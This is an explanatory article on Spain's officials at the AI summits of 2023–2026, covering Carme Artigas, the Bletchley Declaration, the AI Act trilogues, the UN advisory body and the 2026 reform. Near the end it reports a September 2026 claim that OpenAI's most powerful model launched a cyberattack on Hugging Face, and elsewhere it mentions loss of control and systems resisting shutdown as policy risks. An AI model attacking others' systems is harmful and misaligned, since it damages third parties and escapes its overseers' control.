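# Spain's representatives at the AI summits: Carme Artigas and her successors, 2023–2026

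## Who speaks for Spain on AI, and the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023

Governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) between November 2023 and February 2026, and Spain took part in all of them. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. South Korea followed with the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France with the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The titles roughly reflect a change in focus, which the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, describes as a shift from frontier safety and existential risk to economic opportunity. "Frontier AI" was the summits' term for the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and "existential risk" is the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

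In 2023 the Spanish official in charge of AI policy was Carme Artigas, a secretary of state. In Spain, a secretary of state ranks directly below a minister and runs one part of a ministry, rather than heading a department as in Britain or the United States. The cabinet fills and vacates the post by royal decree. Artigas's term ended with the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre* (2023), which the king signed after her minister made the proposal and the cabinet deliberated on it.

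### The offices and the people who held them

Artigas was the first secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, from January 2020 to December 2023. Her successor, Mayte Ledo, was in office by early February 2024, when she represented the secretariat at a UNESCO forum on AI ethics (Spanish government, *The Secretary of State for Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence participates*, 2024). María González Veracruz has held the post since September 2024, according to the profile published with her interview in *María González Veracruz* (de la Llana, 2026).

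The ministers above them changed too. At the time of Bletchley, Nadia Calviño, a deputy prime minister, was in charge of both the economy and digital policy. On 20 November 2023 the government created a separate ministry for digital policy, led by José Luis Escrivá. Óscar López replaced him on 6 September 2024.

| Summit | Minister for digital policy | Secretary of state for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Nadia Calviño | Carme Artigas |
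| Seoul, May 2024 | José Luis Escrivá | Mayte Ledo |
| Paris, February 2025 | Óscar López | María González Veracruz |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Óscar López | María González Veracruz |

These people held the offices on the dates of the summits, but they did not necessarily travel to them. It is surprisingly hard to establish who went to Bletchley.

Artigas came to government from business. In 2006 she co-founded Synergic Partners, which analysed very large data sets for clients. Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms group, bought the company at the end of 2015, and she stayed on as chief executive until it was fully absorbed three years later, according to Euroamerica's *Carme Artigas* (2021). She then advised the boards of international companies until her appointment. In office she introduced a national AI strategy, a plan for digital skills and a charter of digital rights, according to UN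 News' *The UN’s role in setting international rules on AI*. Her secretariat managed almost 30% of Spain's European recovery funds, according to a short biography from Spain's Ministry of Education, *Carme Artigas* (2023).

Spain established the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) on 2 September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit and before the EU had finished its own AI law. The autonomous public agency is based in A Coruña, and Artigas was its president while she was secretary of state. It advises and trains people in the proper use of AI, and it can also inspect systems and impose penalties.

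That law was the AI Act, and negotiating it gave a Spanish secretary of state unusual influence in late 2023. The governments of the EU's member states amend and adopt EU laws in the Council. They take turns chairing it for six months, and the country in the chair negotiates with the European Parliament for all of them. Spain held this presidency from July to December 2023. The Council and the Parliament settle the wording of a law in closed meetings known as trilogues, joined by the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. Artigas led these talks for the Council, working from a mandate that the other governments had approved. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement* reported, for example, that Spain obtained a revised mandate from them before the trilogue of 6 December.

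### What Spain agreed to at Bletchley

Spain was one of the few EU countries with its own seat at the summit. UKTN (2023) reported that by early September only six of the 27 had received invitations: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The same six were the only member states later listed on the summit's declaration. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, represented the EU separately, so Spain attended as one country among others, although it was chairing the Council that autumn.

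The summit's main product was a short joint text, the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It begins with the benefits of AI and familiar harms such as bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content. Its distinctive part is about frontier AI, where the governments affirm that substantial risks may arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They single out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. In the sentence that made the headlines, they see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

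This was strong language for 28 governments that included both the United States and China, though it did not go as far as some of the discussion at the summit. The governments did not use the word "existential" or the phrase "loss of control", which means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They wrote twice of "issues of control" instead, which could cover anything from a misbehaving chatbot to a system that resists shutdown.

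In the declaration, the countries promised to identify the risks they share, build a common scientific understanding of them as capabilities grow, and develop national policies according to risk, including evaluation metrics, safety-testing tools and public-sector expertise. The governments also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies building the most powerful systems, and encouraged those companies to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

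Nearly all of this is voluntary. The text has no deadlines apart from the next meeting, no penalties and no body to monitor compliance, and it allows for approaches that differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That clause was convenient for Spain, which was then in Brussels negotiating binding obligations for AI developers. The declaration neither required nor prevented such obligations.

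Probably no Spanish official physically signed the declaration, although it is common to read that Spain "signed" it. The Australian Government used the verb for all the countries, as did the headline of James and Suleiman's (2023) Reuters report, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*. The report itself says that Britain published the declaration on the opening day, after agreeing the text with the other countries. The Spanish news agency EFE reported, in a piece ALnavío ran as *Casi 30 gobiernos alertan sobre las potenciales consecuencias catastróficas*, that the parties had settled the declaration before the summit. According to the British chair's own statement, the countries "agreed to" it on 1 November. The published version ends with a list of "the countries represented", with no signatures or names of people.

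"Signing" meant that a government told the UK it accepted the wording, which was a separate decision from attending. New Zealand was on the UK government's official list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), but joined the declaration only in October 2024. Chile was not on that list but is named in the declaration. Spain is on both, so its government accepted the text and had a confirmed place at the meeting.

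### Who sat in Spain's seat

The official papers of the summit do not identify Spain's delegate. The declaration and the attendee list give only countries. Britain also published summaries of the roundtables, which name their chairs. For the first day, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists eight chairs, including ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain, but no Spaniard. The companion *AI Safety Summit 2023* paper for the second day lists only British chairs. EFE, which had reason to mention a Spanish minister to its Spanish readers, listed Spain among the countries backing the declaration but named nobody.

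Other governments were easier to follow. The Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023) is a press release devoted to its industry minister's two days at Bletchley. In Italy, Decode39's *AI, innovation and industry. Urso in London (waiting for Meloni)* covered enterprise minister Adolfo Urso's trip while he waited for his prime minister to join him.

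The caption to the group photograph of 2 November does not name a Spaniard either. In it, AFP's photographer Neal (2023) identified ministers or leaders from France, Germany, the United States, Britain, Italy and Australia, along with von der Leyen, the UN Secretary-General and many company executives. This is weaker evidence of absence than it may seem, because the caption also omits the Canadian minister, who was certainly at the summit. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government, and most of them were not in the picture.

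On the second day, ten countries and the EU met ten companies in a more exclusive session to discuss testing the next generation of AI models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists France, Germany and Italy, but not Spain, Ireland or the Netherlands. Spain had signed the general warning about catastrophic harm, but it was not one of the governments that backed the summit's most concrete step, except to the extent that the EU represented its members.

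Artigas's presence at Bletchley is unconfirmed, as is that of any other named Spaniard. Her job makes her an obvious candidate, but Canada and Italy sent full ministers, and by that standard Calviño is just as plausible. Opening a conference in Brussels a few days after the summit, Calviño welcomed it as one of several useful initiatives and noted that it had brought together representatives of the United States and China, ANSA (2023) reported on 8 November. She could have said this whether or not she had attended. A notice in the Spanish ministry's archive or a newspaper report from the week of the summit may well settle the matter.

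No published remark by Artigas on frontier or existential risk has surfaced from the summit or the days around it. Britain's summaries of the roundtables don't attribute points to speakers, so they don't show what Spain said. At the first day's session on loss of control, which Singapore's minister Josephine Teo chaired, participants thought the AI systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control and posed no existential threat. They also thought there was too little evidence to rule out such a threat from future systems, and they raised the possibility of restricting, or even pausing, some frontier development. It is unknown whether anyone from Spain attended the session or agreed with these views.

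Calviño's Brussels speech is the closest thing to a Spanish ministerial view from that month. She wanted to make sure AI leads to "better societies and more resilient economies". She called this "very challenging" because private companies and the world's superpowers were in a technological race, and governments disagreed about the right balance between security and privacy.

Artigas discussed frontier risk after she had left the government, on a panel just after the American election of November 2024 (Fortune, *Can AI be governed?*). She argued that the problem went beyond "the safety in the frontier models of the future" because AI was already affecting human rights. She still took safety seriously, and said countries needed a common framework for risk so that they could agree on what counts as a danger and coordinate their response. Her views are consistent with the Bletchley text, but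 she gave them a year later, so they do not show what Spain's delegate said at the summit.

### Ten days in the autumn of 2023

Artigas had three roles in AI policy when the Bletchley summit opened on 1 November. She was negotiating the AI Act, a binding law, on behalf of the EU's governments, and the Council presidency had met the Parliament's negotiators for a trilogue on 24 October. By the end of that month, the UN had also made her co-chair of its new advisory body on AI. At home, she was responsible for AI policy in Spain, which was about to endorse a voluntary declaration on frontier risk.

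In mid-November, La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023) announced another declaration, which twelve European and Latin American countries had signed at a closed meeting in Madrid chaired by Artigas. Only three of the twelve, Spain, Germany and Chile, had also endorsed the Bletchley text. By 5 December she was back at work on the AI Act, assuring the EU's telecoms ministers that the governments had "enough flexibility to discuss with Parliament" (Eunews, 2023).

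## The AI Act negotiations under the Spanish presidency

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its basic design was stable when Spain took over the Council presidency in July 2023. The act would ban a handful of uses of AI, require checks on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and leave most of the rest alone. The original proposal had no rules for foundation models, the large models that companies can adapt to many tasks and that run services such as ChatGPT. Parliament added some in June 2023, just as the trilogues were starting.

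### A compromise that lasted five days

On 17 October the presidency sent the other governments a paper outlining possible compromises, the Brussels news site Euractiv reported. After the trilogue of 24 October, Parliament and the governments seemed close to agreement on foundation models, according to Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023). Parliament gave up its plan to treat all the models alike. Every developer would have to publish some information, and only the most powerful models, which mostly came from outside Europe, would face stricter duties.

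The presidency turned this into a draft on 5 November. All providers would document what their models could and couldn't do, and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also register them in a public EU database, assess their "systemic" risks (those that could spread through the whole market) and undergo audits. Two days later the presidency proposed giving the Commission sole power to enforce some of these duties, according to the law firm Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The most powerful models would also face adversarial evaluation, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

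The negotiators still disagreed about which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to decide within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

Unity in the Council then broke down at a working party on 9 November, where several governments spoke against any rules for foundation models. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting together the next day because the presidency had no clear mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser on Parliament's side, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, that as they left the room he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance", but by the following Wednesday he was back to even odds.

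France and Germany led the opposition, with Italy's support. Each had a start-up that hoped to compete with OpenAI, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should cover what people do with a model, not the model itself. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) reposted. Mensch pointed out that nobody regulates the programming language C just because people can write malware in it.

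A small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can do little to find out how that model works or get it changed. If the rules covered only uses of AI, the company would bear the whole burden of compliance. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, made roughly this argument and noted that an alliance of small and medium-sized European digital firms wanted duties on the models. Mistral therefore represented only some European businesses.

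### The Madrid declaration

About a week after the walkout, Artigas hosted an assembly of the European AI Alliance in Madrid. She sat on a panel about the AI Act with Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who led Parliament's negotiating team. Twelve countries signed the declaration at her closed session: Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Slovenia, Spain and seven Latin American or Caribbean countries (Argentina, Chile, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay).

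The twelve promised to exchange regulatory measures and good practice, and to bring their AI rules closer together ahead of a summit in Colombia in 2025. They also agreed to encourage AI that works in Spanish, Portuguese and other official EU languages, and to set up test environments to help start-ups and small firms. La Moncloa's account doesn't mention catastrophic risk, the subject of the Bletchley Declaration two weeks earlier. Germany signed while resisting binding rules for AI models in Brussels, which suggests that the text required little of its signatories.

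### Getting a mandate back

In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. According to Table.Media, the presidency replied publicly on 20 November, "We appreciate the contribution and will continue our efforts to reach an agreement."

Artigas could not easily outvote France, Germany and Italy. The three countries had almost half of the EU's population, and with one more government they could have blocked the law in the Council.

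The Commission had circulated a compromise the day before. It kept two tiers but softened the duties, and it replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Models would be classified as posing a systemic risk, at least initially, by the computing power used to train them. The Commission also offered the three governments non-binding codes of practice.

On 27 November the presidency told Parliament's negotiators that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Spain was arguing against its own proposal of three weeks earlier, presumably because the governments it represented had not agreed to anything stronger. The member states' ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December.

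Artigas told the EU's telecoms ministers on 5 December, "We are very hopeful," according to Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023). She conceded that some of the governments' positions were still far from Parliament's. "The important thing is to reach a political agreement," she added, according to Eunews's *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023). Officials could finish the technical details later.

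### The final trilogue

The talks opened at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December. Time was short, because Belgium would take over the presidency in January and Europeans would elect a new Parliament in June. IAPP (2023) warned that failure could delay the law by at least a year. On Wednesday the Council mistakenly announced an agreement on its website, then quickly took the notice down.

The negotiators provisionally settled the rules for foundation models in that first session but could not agree on law enforcement. They suspended the talks at 1pm on Thursday, after 22 hours. By then it was clear that the presidency's proposal on law enforcement would not win a majority in Parliament, according to a Euractiv summary reposted in apDC's *AI Act, Product Liability Directive, Platform Workers’ Rulebook reach political agreement* (2023). The negotiators resumed at 9am on Friday and reached a deal shortly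 before midnight. Reports of the total negotiating time range from 35 to 37 hours, and the start and finish times given by Agence Europe add up to almost 37.

### How they settled foundation models

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the Commission. Codes of practice help companies meet these duties but do not replace them. Open-source models are exempt from the lighter rules unless they pose systemic risk or form part of a high-risk system.

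The stricter duties apply above a threshold of 10^25 operations, where an operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, carried out during training. The usual estimate of the total is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The factor of 6 comes from the operations needed for each parameter per token, which are about two to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the correction.

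Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the 10^25 threshold. If the developer used only 5 trillion tokens, the total would be 6 × 10^24 and the stricter duties would not apply under this test.

Some early reports, including one by Agence Europe, wrongly described the threshold as a measure of computing speed. The Irish Times made the same mistake in *EU agrees ‘historic’ deal with world’s first laws to regulate AI* (2023), which referred to operations "per second". The threshold counts total operations, so a slow computer that runs for long enough can also cross it. The Irish Times's sources thought that GPT-4 was the only existing model that would qualify.

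A developer can estimate training compute before releasing a model, or even before training it, but compute is a crude proxy for danger. Stanford CRFM had recommended using a model's impact on society instead, with measures such as the number of users or of applications built on it. These would track consequences better, but a regulator could apply them only once the model was in wide use.

### How they settled police use of biometrics

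Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Police might use it in real time by comparing live camera footage of a public square with a list of suspects. Parliament wanted to ban this, while the governments wanted more freedom for their police forces.

The agreement banned police from using real-time identification, with exceptions. With prior judicial authorisation, and within limits of time and place, they may use it to search for victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking, to prevent a specific terrorist threat, or to find suspects in a list of serious crimes. *The world’s first legislation on artificial intelligence developments and uses* (Baccini, 2023) lists murder, rape, armed robbery and environmental crime among them. Police may use identification on recorded footage only to find a particular person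 convicted or suspected of a serious crime. In an emergency, they may deploy a high-risk AI tool before it has passed its usual assessment.

Parliament obtained other bans in return. Nobody may build facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or CCTV, and employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions. The negotiators also agreed to ban social scoring and some forms of predictive policing.

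### Who got what

| Part of the deal | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|
| Two tiers of duties for foundation models | Spanish presidency |
| Training compute as the measure of systemic risk | Commission |
| Binding duties instead of codes alone | Parliament, and the presidency in its early November draft |
| Codes of practice alongside the duties | Commission, to accommodate France, Germany and Italy |
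| Reports on models' energy use | Parliament |
| A longer list of banned uses | Parliament |
| Police exceptions and the emergency procedure | Council |
| Exemption for military and defence AI | Council, with France in the lead |

Agence Europe judged that Parliament had prevailed on foundation models and the Council on security. That seems about right, although the model rules stayed close to the Commission's compromise, as Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* had noted on the Friday. The presidency supplied the two-tier structure and kept the talks going after the walkout, but it also lost on some points. It had wanted to abolish the exemption for open-source models, according to Mangin's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, and the audits it proposed are missing from Agence Europe's list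 of the final duties.

It is harder to say how much of this was Artigas's own work. She led the Council's team, but the talks were closed, and a presidency has to argue for what the other governments will accept. For example, we can't infer her own view of facial recognition from the police exceptions.

### The arguments over the deal

Just after the agreement, Artigas said, "We feel very proud" (En Segundos, *Ley mundial regulará la inteligencia artificial*, 2023). In the Council of the EU's press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), she called the deal "a historical achievement" and said the negotiators had kept "an extremely delicate balance" between encouraging AI and respecting fundamental rights.

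Many people thought she had struck the wrong balance, though they disagreed about which side she had favoured too much. Three days later, French President Emmanuel Macron said it was "not a good idea" to regulate "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023). Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the industry group DigitalEurope complained that companies would spend money "on lawyers instead of hiring AI engineers", according to a report carried by Today in the Markets.

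Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that the law would strengthen innovation and give companies legal certainty, ANSA (2024) reported. A year later, Artigas told a start-up forum that the claim that the Act was killing innovation was an "absolute lie", according to Science|Business' *EU is ‘losing the narrative battle’ over AI Act, says UN adviser* (2024). She accused the United States of promoting this claim to discourage investment and make European start-ups cheaper to buy.

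Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, agreed that American companies had an interest in this story but saw a "kernel of truth" in it. Clark Parsons of the European Startup Network attributed the exodus to San Francisco mostly to better access to capital and customers there. None of them had much evidence about the Act's effects, because its first duties did not apply until February 2025.

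Civil-society groups had the opposite complaint. During the suspension, Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now called the package that Parliament was under pressure to accept "an absolute disgrace". After the deal, EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) acknowledged some gains for fundamental rights but said the law had failed to put people first. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch thought even the foundation-model rules were "rather minimal". Tudorache answered that Parliament had never wanted to deny police the tools to fight crime, and that it had secured a ban on AI that predicts who might commit a crime. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the law, wrote in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) that "we do not want any mass surveillance in Europe".

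The negotiators had agreed on principles but left much of the wording for later. On 22 December the presidency produced a text containing the biometric exceptions. The German MEP Svenja Hahn said it had a loophole that was not in the original agreement, and called this an attack on civil rights, according to Argia's *Eskubide zibilak arriskuan al daude Europan*.

### Artigas leaves, and the law passes

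Artigas left office five days later. The royal decree of 27 December included thanks for her services but gave no reason for her departure. Her post stayed vacant until January, when the government chose Mayte Ledo, the digital minister's chief of staff, to fill it (Newsbook, *Mayte Ledo, nueva secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial*, 2024).

The deal still needed the governments' approval. On the night of the agreement, Artigas had said that France and Germany supported the text, but according to Bertuzzi (2024), both received it coldly, as did Italy, and France tried to gather enough opposition to win changes or even reject it. Belgium, which now held the Council presidency, refused to reopen the main provisions. Germany gave way in the last week, Italy decided not to oppose the law, and France agreed "with strict conditions". All 27 ambassadors approved the text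 on 2 February 2024. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

### The reform of 2026

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a reform called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 7 May 2026, and the reform entered into force on 27 July. High-risk systems in areas such as employment, biometrics and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products such as lifts and toys have until 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* explains that technical standards should be ready before the rules start to apply. The Act's original bans and its duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect in 2025.

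Spain's main contribution was a ban on sexual deepfakes, which it proposed in January 2026 after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had generated nude images of women and children. The ban covers AI systems that create realistic intimate images, video or audio of people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that create child sexual abuse material, according to La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026). Spain shares the credit with France, which supported the amendment, and with Parliament. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

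On the rest of the reform, Spain mostly defended the law Artigas had helped negotiate. Parliament wanted to move the AI rules for medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery into the separate laws for those products, and Spain objected that this would deregulate and fragment the market. In the end, only the rules for industrial machinery moved, a change the German company Siemens and the Dutch company ASML had wanted. The European Consumer Organisation regretted the weaker law, while the technology lobby CCIA said lawmakers should have gone further, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*.

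## Artigas as co-chair of the UN advisory body on AI

Artigas left the Spanish government in December 2023 but remained co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a post the UN had given her that October. The body was a group of experts asked to work out how countries might govern AI together. Secretary-General António Guterres launched it in New York on 26 October. He told reporters that an app had shown him giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he doesn't speak, according to the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

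### The body and its members

Guterres had first proposed the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2020. His call for experts in August 2023 produced more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, according to the body's slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The terms of reference provided for 38 members and a secretary, which is probably why some reports give a total of 38 and others 39. The members came from 33 countries, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

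The other co-chair was James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google. The members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Academics from China and Russia also served on the body, as did a Franciscan friar.

Artigas became a member of the advisory body on 26 October 2023 and was co-chair within five days. The United Nations' official list of 26 October, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), includes her but doesn't identify the chairs. The body held its first meeting online the next day. On 31 October, ETCentric's *Google, Microsoft, Sony Tapped for UN AI Governance Board* (2023) named her and Manyika as co-chairs. Some accounts date her appointment to November rather than late October, and those dates probably come from later coverage, such as an article by ESMARTCITY (2023)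 on 28 November.

All the members served in a personal capacity, so Artigas never formally represented Spain on the body. The UN's October list gave her government title, and its later page, *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, changed this to "Former Secretary of State". After leaving office, she still met the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, to discuss the body's progress, El Cronista reported.

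### What the final report found

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The body concluded that the world had a "global governance deficit" in AI, with gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

To measure representation, the body counted the countries that took part in each of seven international initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. One of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7, including Spain, could have taken part in all seven. The 118 absent countries, most of them in the global South, are therefore better evidence for the body's complaint.

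On coordination, the members worried that separate initiatives would produce incompatible rules, and noted that no UN agency covered AI as a whole. On implementation, they complained that compliance with existing principles "often rests on voluntarism". They also wrote that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it would develop.

The body made seven recommendations:

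1. An independent scientific panel, partly modelled on the UN's climate panel. Its experts would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged.
2. A policy dialogue twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings. Governments, companies and civil society would compare their approaches, discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents.
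3. A standards exchange, with a register of definitions and technical standards. The main standards organisations had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024 without agreeing on what words like "fairness" and "safety" meant.
4. A network of training centres, which would teach officials about AI governance and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to data and computing power.
5. A global fund for countries that could not otherwise get these things, with contributions from governments and companies in money or in kind.
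6. A global framework for training data, covering where the data comes from and how people can share it. It would offer model contracts and common principles, and would not create new legal rights.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six.

None of the recommendations would let the UN compel a government or company to do anything, even though the report criticises voluntary compliance. The members defended this by saying they had looked for what the UN "could realistically" achieve within a year. They admitted they had hesitated between pragmatism and ambition and said they had resolved to pursue both, but the recommendations are mostly pragmatic.

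The membership is also open to criticism. The report says that the concentration of decision-making in the technology sector "cannot be justified", yet a Google executive co-chaired the body, and employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and Hugging Face sat on it. These five were a small minority, and companies hold much of the knowledge about the most capable models. But although members served in a personal capacity, their employers still had an interest in the outcome.

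### The survey of experts

Guterres's technology office surveyed experts for the body between 13 and 25 May 2024, and 348 people from 68 countries replied. They rated on a five-point scale how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. The office also asked about 14 kinds of harm, including these:

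| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others outside the state | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states against individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
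| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

Loss of control came under "unintended autonomous actions", which ranked second-lowest of the 14 risks. The question only covered the period to November 2025, so the low ranking doesn't show that most of the experts dismissed the risk. Someone who expected a catastrophe in 2035 could consistently have answered "not concerned". Experts from the UN's Western group of countries rated this risk 2.95 out of 5 on average, while those from outside the group rated it 3.28.

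Women were more concerned than men about every harm on the list. The 127 respondents with technical experience training or developing AI were slightly less concerned than the others about most of the harms.

The survey's sample was broad but not random. The organisers invited people from their own networks and the advisory body's, then added others whom early respondents recommended. Half were nationals of the Western group, and 21% of all respondents were American. The survey is therefore a reasonable guide to what people close to the UN process worried about in 2024, but a weaker guide to the opinions of AI experts in general.

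### The agency that Spain wanted

Spain had wanted an International AI Agency, which would have been much stronger than a panel and a dialogue. Artigas argued for the agency in the summer of 2023. According to an EFE report in El Cronista, she said that Sánchez, if re-elected, would raise the idea at the UN General Assembly in September and offer to host the headquarters in Spain.

By the end of October 2023, Artigas was co-chairing the UN advisory body on AI. Under its terms of reference, the final report could set out the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency. At Bletchley, Guterres said the group would begin by studying models of technology governance that had worked, according to GZERO Media's *The UN takes on AI* (2023).

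The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI considered an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but concluded that "we are not recommending this action currently". Its main reasons were that its consultations had not shown a need for such an agency and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

The report also explains why the obvious model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), fits AI badly. Under the IAEA's bargain, countries share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy in return for guarantees that nobody will use it to make more weapons. Inspectors can check this because nuclear technology depends on specific materials, governments control much of the infrastructure, and the weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI has no equivalent material, private companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities, and AI weapons may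 be cheap to build and easy to hide. The agencies for aviation and shipping are also imperfect guides, since civilian and military aircraft are much easier to separate than civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI model.

The members thought governments might later need an agency if developers were about to build uncontrollable systems, if nobody could trace a deployed system back to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence". The agency might set safety standards, investigate incidents and check that countries were keeping their promises.

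The report acknowledged that a response that waited for these signs might come too late. It proposed that the scientific panel monitor emerging threats. But some of the best evidence would come from models that companies had not released, and the panel would have no power to demand access to them.

It is unclear whether Artigas changed her mind about the agency or lost the argument, because the report expresses a "majority consensus" and does not attribute views to individual members. Shortly before its publication, she warned that there would be no governance of AI if countries did not approve the report's proposals at the UN, according to Newsbook (2024). That suggests she was willing to settle for what governments would accept, as she had in the AI Act talks.

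Sánchez was still using the nuclear comparison a year later. In a September 2025 speech at the UN, he said that the UN had promoted the IAEA in 1957 and that no country had used nuclear weapons against another since (La Moncloa, 2025). This gives the agency rather too much credit, because no country had done so in the twelve years before 1957 either.

### Artigas on the risks of AI

As co-chair, Artigas usually presented AI as an opportunity that the world might waste or share unfairly. She compared it to the steam engine and electricity in a commentary, *Desbloquear el potencial de la Inteligencia Artificial*, and argued that the UN was uniquely placed to help countries cooperate on it. In September 2024 she told Newsbook that the next five years would determine the winners and losers of the following two decades, and she wanted to make sure the global South was not excluded.

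Artigas later became a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, which studies international security and public policy. By October 2026 she was also an operating partner at the investment firm Nazca Capital, where she chaired the technology committee.

Existential risk from AI suddenly became a mainstream subject in Spain in September 2026. Frisach (2026), in *La veritat que s'amaga darrere del pànic*, reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning of a 10% chance that AI would end humanity, and that OpenAI's most powerful model had launched a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Artigas appeared on Catalan television to discuss the panic, and on the same day she published an opinion piece, *La IA se ha caído de un guindo*, whose title plays on a Spanish idiom for naivety. Artigas (2026) argued that the industry had known about the risks of its own technology for years and had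 spent those years avoiding supervision.

This argument is about responsibility and holds whether the chance of extinction is 10% or far lower. It also fits her emphasis in 2024 on harms that were already happening.

In October 2026 she told Agenda Pública (2026) that the great right under threat from AI was the freedom to form one's own opinion. Losing that freedom is close to the harm that most worried the experts in the UN survey. She also said that not everything that is technically possible should be done.

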